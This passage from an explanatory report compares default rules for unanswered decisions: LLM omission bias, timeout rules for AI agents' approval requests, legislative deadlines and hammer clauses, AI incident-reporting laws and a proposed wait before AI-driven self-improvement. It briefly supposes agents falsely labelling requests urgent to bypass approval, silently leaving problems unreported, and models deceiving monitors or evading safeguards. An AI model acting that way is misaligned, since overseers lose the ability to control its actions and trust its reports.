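Larger models showed less omission bias than smaller ones in all three families that Lee and colleagues compared. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a low rate of omission bias but was still inconsistent. The rates would be lower for ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues chose these 218 because a model playing five kinds of moral philosopher gave conflicting answers to them. In random samples from the full set of 657, omission bias was about half as common.

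Another problem with these figures is that "no" always means inaction in this test, so a model that simply prefers the word "no" would appear to prefer inaction. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the two preferences in 1.35 million trials with ten models. With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly preferred the word "no", scoring 0.70 on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible preference, but it showed almost no preference for rejecting a proposal once the answers were neutral labels such as A and B. Some of its apparent omission bias may therefore be a preference for the word. A newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, had almost no preference between the words but leaned towards approving whatever the question proposed, so a company can't assume that its next model will err in the same direction as its last.

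These results matter if a company uses a language model to judge the requests that people don't reach. If the company asks whether an action should go ahead, a model that tends to answer "no" will block it. If the company asks whether someone should stop the action, the same model will allow it. The model would mostly repeat the default, but the company's records would show 80 more decisions a day. Asking the question both ways would reveal the problem, and the company could send any request with contradictory answers to a person.

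Instructions can help, but some make omission bias worse. When Lee and colleagues told eight models to think step by step, average omission bias fell from 30% to 14%, while action bias rose from 6% to 14%. When they told the models to imagine the same situation with the default reversed, omission bias rose to 57%. The researchers suspect this happened because the models had to give a tentative answer first, often "no", and then generated reasons to keep it.

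None of this shows how omission bias affects an agent in the middle of a long task. A model biased toward inaction might escalate more often to avoid acting. But sending a request is also an action, so the model might instead leave a problem alone without telling anyone.

### When holding does harm

There is a good case for holding unanswered requests by default. Waiting keeps the choice open, since the shop can still pay the $800 refund tomorrow, but a company may never recover a database that an agent has deleted. It is also easier to notice when the system wrongly holds an action than when it wrongly takes one. A customer waiting for a refund will probably complain, but nobody may discover a harmful action. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* proposes judging a bias by how well it works in practice. By that standard, some reluctance to act is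 useful in an agent that can delete files.

The case for waiting is weaker when the harm grows in the meantime. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* lists permanently blocking a bank account among the actions that may need human approval. If a thief is emptying the account, waiting for approval gives the thief more time. Under Roitman's rule, an agent has reason to ask when an action is irreversible, but inaction can also cause irreversible harm, as it did to the trout in the polluted lake.

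Suppose an agent notices at night that someone may have broken into a company's server. It asks for permission to disconnect the server, but nobody will answer until morning. The agent estimates a 30% chance that the intruder is real. A real intruder would do $2,000 of damage an hour, and disconnecting the server would cost $500 an hour in lost sales. Waiting has an expected cost of $600 an hour, so the agent should disconnect the server. It should wait only if the chance of a real intruder is below 25%. Whether the agent disconnects the server or waits, an employee can still decide in the morning whether to keep it online. If the agent had asked to erase the server instead, the company would have a much stronger reason to make it wait.

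A single timeout rule for all requests therefore makes little sense. A company could choose each request's default based on what waiting would do and whether anyone can undo the action.

| | Waiting does little harm | Waiting does serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| The action can be undone | Hold, or go ahead and review later | Go ahead and alert someone |
| The action cannot be undone | Hold | Take a smaller, reversible step and call another reviewer |

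For the bank account, the smaller step could be a temporary freeze. Tallam's system can similarly narrow what an agent may do or change the details of an action, instead of only allowing or forbidding it. Even a freeze can do harm, for example if the suspected thief is actually the owner trying to pay the rent.

While it waits, the agent in *Agent-First Tool API* can also work on other tasks, tell the user about the pending request or plan an alternative. This makes waiting less wasteful, but it could make a forgotten request harder to notice because the agent still looks busy.

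The hardest part may be deciding which requests are urgent. If agents judge this themselves, an agent under pressure to finish its task has a reason to call everything urgent, and so does an attacker who has gained control of one. It is safer for the company to list the urgent kinds of action in advance. The list will miss some emergencies, so the company will still need someone who answers at night.

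## Which rules keep a postponement from becoming permanent?

A company can decide in advance what its system does when nobody answers an AI agent. Legislatures can do much the same for public bodies, but more often they set a deadline without specifying what happens if the body misses it.

### How much do deadlines help?

OSHA's record suggests that deadlines may speed up rulemaking considerably. GAO found that Congress or a court had set deadlines for 9 of the agency's 58 significant standards. Those nine took 55 months on average, which implies an average of about 100 months for the other 49.

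Deadlines probably explain only part of that gap. For at least three of the nine, Congress also excused OSHA from some of its usual procedures, such as collecting public comments. OSHA met a six-month deadline to revise its standard on bloodborne diseases, but it had started the revision before Congress passed the law that set the deadline. Congress may also tend to set deadlines for standards that are urgent or easy to write, which OSHA might have finished sooner anyway.

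Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, studied a much wider range of federal rules and found a smaller effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* reports that an average rule in their study took 511 days and that a deadline shortened this by around 100. About 8% of rules had a deadline, and agencies met it 27% of the time. A deadline can therefore speed up an agency that still misses it, perhaps because officials give the work more attention or because a late agency is easier to sue.

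Congress sometimes sets more deadlines than an agency can meet. Mastrodimos (2023) counts more than 1,400 deadlines that federal agencies have missed, and notes that a single 1984 law on hazardous waste set at least 44 for the EPA. The EPA missed 256 of the 338 deadlines it faced under the Clean Air Act. Deadlines don't help an agency decide what to do first when nearly every task has one, but setting them for only a few tasks hurts the rest of its work. Officials at the federal mine safety agency told GAO that deadlines make their priorities clear but sometimes force them to set other issues aside.

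At a Senate hearing on GAO's findings in April 2012, Randy Rabinowitz of the watchdog group OMB Watch asked Congress to set mandatory deadlines for OSHA. Senator Mike Enzi replied that scientific experts should decide the timing (Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking*). His objection makes sense when nobody knows how long the research will take, but it is hard to apply to the heat standard, which government scientists first recommended in 1972.

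### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A deadline can also lead to worse decisions. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees that help fund its reviews, and in return the agency has accepted targets for how fast it decides. By 2008, its target was to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or within six for priority drugs, though this was not legally binding. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The targets were not the only cause, because the fees also paid for more reviewers.

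In a March 2008 study of these targets in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals had begun to bunch in the last weeks before the target date. They then compared drugs approved in the final two months with drugs approved at other times.

| What happened to the drug later | Odds, compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
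|---|---|---|
| It left the market for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| It received a "black-box" warning, the FDA's strongest | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| The maker stopped selling at least one form of it | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The confidence intervals are wide because few drugs leave the market. If 2% of the other drugs left the market, the estimate of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of the last-minute approvals did too, but the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 36%.

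Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported at the time that the FDA rejected the finding and was preparing a rebuttal. FDA officials later criticised the study in a letter to the journal. An alternative explanation is that drugs with doubtful safety take the longest to review, so they would reach the deadline more often even if nobody hurried. In that case, drugs that went past the deadline should have done at least as badly, and they were in the comparison group.

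In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA had approved just before its deadlines, and suggested that the deadlines cut short the final discussions. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li found in 2021 that approvals in several countries surge in December, at the end of each month and before major holidays, and that the drugs approved in those surges had more serious side effects. No law sets a deadline on 31 December, so officials seem to hurry even when the only pressure is their own wish to finish pending work.

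None of these studies assigned deadlines at random, and the size of the effect remains uncertain, but the evidence seems good enough to affect how a legislature designs a deadline. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", according to Psychiatric Times. More staff can shorten a queue without reducing the time reviewers spend on each drug.

### When silence counts as an answer

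If the FDA misses its target date for reviewing a drug, the drug stays off the market. The deadline pressures the agency to decide but doesn't change what happens if it fails to. A legislature can instead specify in law whether an agency's failure to act by a deadline counts as approval or denial.

French law long treated two months of silence from a public authority as a refusal, which at least gave applicants something to challenge in court. A reform that began to apply in November 2014 made silence count as approval by default, though with a great many exceptions. Some projects are subject to both kinds of rule. In the United States, a company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies to the FDA, unless the agency objects. But an ethics board must also approve the trial, so a backlog at the board can delay it even after the FDA's 30 days have passed without objection.

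Counting silence as approval protects applicants from a slow office. It also approves any application the office had no time to read, as the "approve" timeout rule does for AI agents. That risk is reasonable when the permit is for putting tables on a pavement, but a poor one when it is for a chemical plant.

*Hammer clauses* go further by setting a specific consequence for a missed deadline, often a rule that takes effect without another decision. The Congressional Research Service gives three examples.

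| Law | What happens if the agency misses the deadline | Who then has a reason to want a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 amendments on hazardous waste | Certain ways of disposing of the waste become illegal | Companies that use them |
| 1990 law on food labels | The agency's proposed rules become final | Anyone who wants the proposal changed |
| 1988 budget law for transport agencies | Some offices go without part of their budget until they issue a rule | The agency |

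The 1984 law is the most instructive because it reversed who gained from delay. Companies that buried hazardous waste had benefited while the EPA studied the problem. Under the law, they would lose the right to bury certain wastes unless the EPA found within 32 months that people and the environment would be safe without a ban. This gave the companies a reason to send the agency good evidence quickly. A legislature could treat AI hiring tools the same way, by banning untested tools from a set date unless the labour authority has issued its testing rules by then. Vendors who had been happy to wait would then want the rules issued sooner.

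Hammers appear to work. In a 1995 case study of the food label law, the legal scholar Elizabeth Magill found that the FDA, which habitually missed deadlines, put labels at or near the top of its agenda and largely met this one. Nobody had to sue, because the clause is self-enforcing. But the agency neglected other duties, left decisions to lower-level staff and arguably had too little time for some of the scientific questions, which are problems that ordinary deadlines also cause, though less severely.

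If the consequence of missing a deadline is too harsh, the legislature may block it, as happened with Medicare's scheduled cuts to doctors' fees. If it is too mild, the agency may prefer it to making a decision. For example, an agency that likes its own proposal could ignore every objection and let the proposal become final by missing the deadline. Opponents might then argue in court that the agency had skipped the steps the law requires.

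### Dates that end a wait, and dates that end a rule

A backstop date is useful when a rule takes effect only after an event that someone can delay, such as the availability of technical standards in the EU's first proposal to postpone its high-risk AI duties. It limits what companies can gain by causing a delay, but the legislature that set it can still change it, as Colorado's legislators did twice with the start date of their AI law.

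Expiry clauses, also known as sunset clauses, end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the law's supporters have to win another vote. In 1994, the United States banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years. Congress did not renew the ban, and the rifles became legal again in 2004 without a repeal vote. Renewal can also become a habit. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave several new surveillance powers an expiry date at the end of 2005. It then made most of them permanent and repeatedly extended the others until they lapsed in March 2020.

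An expiry clause therefore determines who wins if legislators do nothing, but it does not reliably make them reconsider. In 2004, the opponents of the rifle ban won this way. This makes an expiry clause suitable for measures that a legislature adopts quickly and on little evidence, including early rules for AI, but only if letting the measure lapse would do less harm than keeping it by mistake.

The same device can work on a postponement. Suppose a law lets the labour authority postpone its testing rules by one year at most twice, after which a simple standard rule applies. If the authority faces the same 20% yearly risk of losing its rule as the regulator in the earlier example, it has a 64% chance of still being able to act after two postponements, compared with 33% after five.

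The Clean Air Act has a milder rule against policy drift, which requires the EPA to review its standards for toxic air pollutants at least every eight years and revise them if necessary. If the review is late, the old standard stays in force, which preserves existing protection but gives nobody a strong reason to hurry. OSHA has no such duty, and its officials told GAO that many of its standards lag behind advances in technology.

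### Making a body explain each postponement

A duty to give reasons is meant to make a bad postponement harder to defend, without changing the date or the default. Sant'Ambrogio's *Agency Delays* proposes a version for American courts in which the burden of proof shifts once the agency starts work on the substance of the decision. Before then, while the agency is busy with other priorities, anyone who sues must show that the delay does more harm than good. After that, the agency must justify any further delay with reasons drawn from the law it is carrying out.

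This division lets agencies choose what to work on first, and it targets the stage where stalling is easiest to recognise. It could also give an agency a reason to put off the substantive work, since the heavier burden begins only once that work starts.

Giving reasons for a delay does not guarantee a prompt decision. In 2003, the EPA denied a four-year-old petition to limit greenhouse gases from new vehicles, partly because it said the time was not right. In 2007, the Supreme Court ordered the agency to reconsider, but the agency left the decision to the next administration. The EPA did not conclude that the gases endanger human health until December 2009. The written reasons for the 2003 denial gave a court something to reject, as the Agriculture Secretary's statement on DDT had, but they didn't make the agency decide faster.

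Reasons for postponing a decision are more useful if they commit the body to something outsiders can check later. The labour authority could announce that it is waiting for a trial of 20 hiring tools, with results due in June, and that it will propose a rule if more than two tools favour men over equally qualified women. If four tools fail, the authority must propose the rule or explain publicly why it has changed its mind. The FDA's 2016 postponement on three soap ingredients met only half of this standard, because the agency set no date for its own decision.

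There is little evidence on whether such a duty shortens delays, and a body determined to delay can always find another study to wait for. But the duty takes almost no effort to carry out.

### How fast must AI companies report an accident?

The main deadlines in American state AI laws apply to companies and concern information more than decisions. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They have 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards (Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*). The report must give the incident's date, describe it briefly, explain why it qualifies, and state whether it involved a model in internal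 use, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls this limit one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. New York also has a 24-hour limit for imminent danger, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

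New York's deadline is one-fifth as long as California's, but it can start later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that California counts from the discovery of an incident and New York from the company's determination that one has occurred. If a developer finds records on 1 March suggesting that a model deceived its monitors, but isn't sure until 21 March, California's period could start on 1 March and New York's would start on 21 March.

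| | Report due |
|---|---|
| California, if the company discovered the incident on 1 March | 16 March |
| New York | 24 March |
| California, if the company discovered it only on 21 March | 5 April |

The shorter deadline could therefore fall eight days after the longer one. The shorter deadline also gives a company a reason to delay its conclusion, as any deadline does when the party it binds decides when it starts. New York could limit this delay by capping the length of an investigation, but some investigation is necessary. If developers had to report every odd result at once, the state office would soon have a backlog.

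A company that misses these deadlines breaks the law, and in California the attorney general can seek civil penalties (Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?*). But the model stays in use by default, whether or not the company reports.

SB 53 is stricter about new releases. Developers must publish a transparency report, with the results of their assessments of catastrophic risk, before they release or modify a frontier model, so a company whose report is late must delay the release. A company that released a model weeks before its safety report, as Google and xAI did in 2025, would now be breaking the law in California. For models used only inside the company, developers must send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. As with the incident reports, a company that is late can keep using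 the model.

### Amodei's proposed wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a rule that would make waiting the default. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. A company that developed a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

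Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter version as an experiment, and will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of the competitive pressure on the company. Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. It says it used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

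Anthropic's training delay ends only when the company is satisfied with its own progress, whereas the 14-day wait ends on schedule whether or not anyone has learned anything.

| Rule | What happens if nobody decides anything | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| State deadlines for reporting incidents | The model stays in use | A separate decision by the company or the authorities |
| California's transparency report | The new model stays off the market | The company publishes the report |
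| Amodei's wait, for the first 60 to 90 days | The model does not help build its successors | The period runs out |
| Amodei's wait, afterwards | The model may help build its successors | The agency has lengthened the wait |
| Anthropic's training delay | Training does not begin | Anthropic judges that it is ready |

A wait of fixed length cannot become permanent by accident, and a company can plan around it. But it may be too short for the assessment that would justify it. Transluce's six-week assessment at OpenAI would not fit into 14 days, and Apollo Research's four-month assessment would not fit into 90 days.

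Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much the wait would slow AI down, using a forecasting model with wide error margins. In the median results, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by two and four weeks, respectively. Postponing one model's initial training by six weeks would gain only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland supports the wait but wants a longer one, and would prefer to pause AI research while the United States seeks an agreement with China.

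The estimates also assume, generously, that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's rule would cover only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could try to improve its models in steps too small to trigger the wait. Legislators could close that gap by comparing each model with the last one that completed the wait. If three successive models were each 10% better than the one before on some agreed measure, the third would be 33% better than the last model that completed the wait, and a new wait would begin.

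After 60 to 90 days, the agency's silence would count as permission. If the agency were understaffed, or its leaders wanted to avoid blame for holding back an American company, the most worrying models would go ahead on the same day as the harmless ones. The law could instead extend the wait automatically while an independent assessment is unfinished, up to a final limit of perhaps 180 days. Evaluators would then have the time they need but could not block a model indefinitely, and the agency would have to make a formal decision only if it wanted to block the model beyond the final limit.
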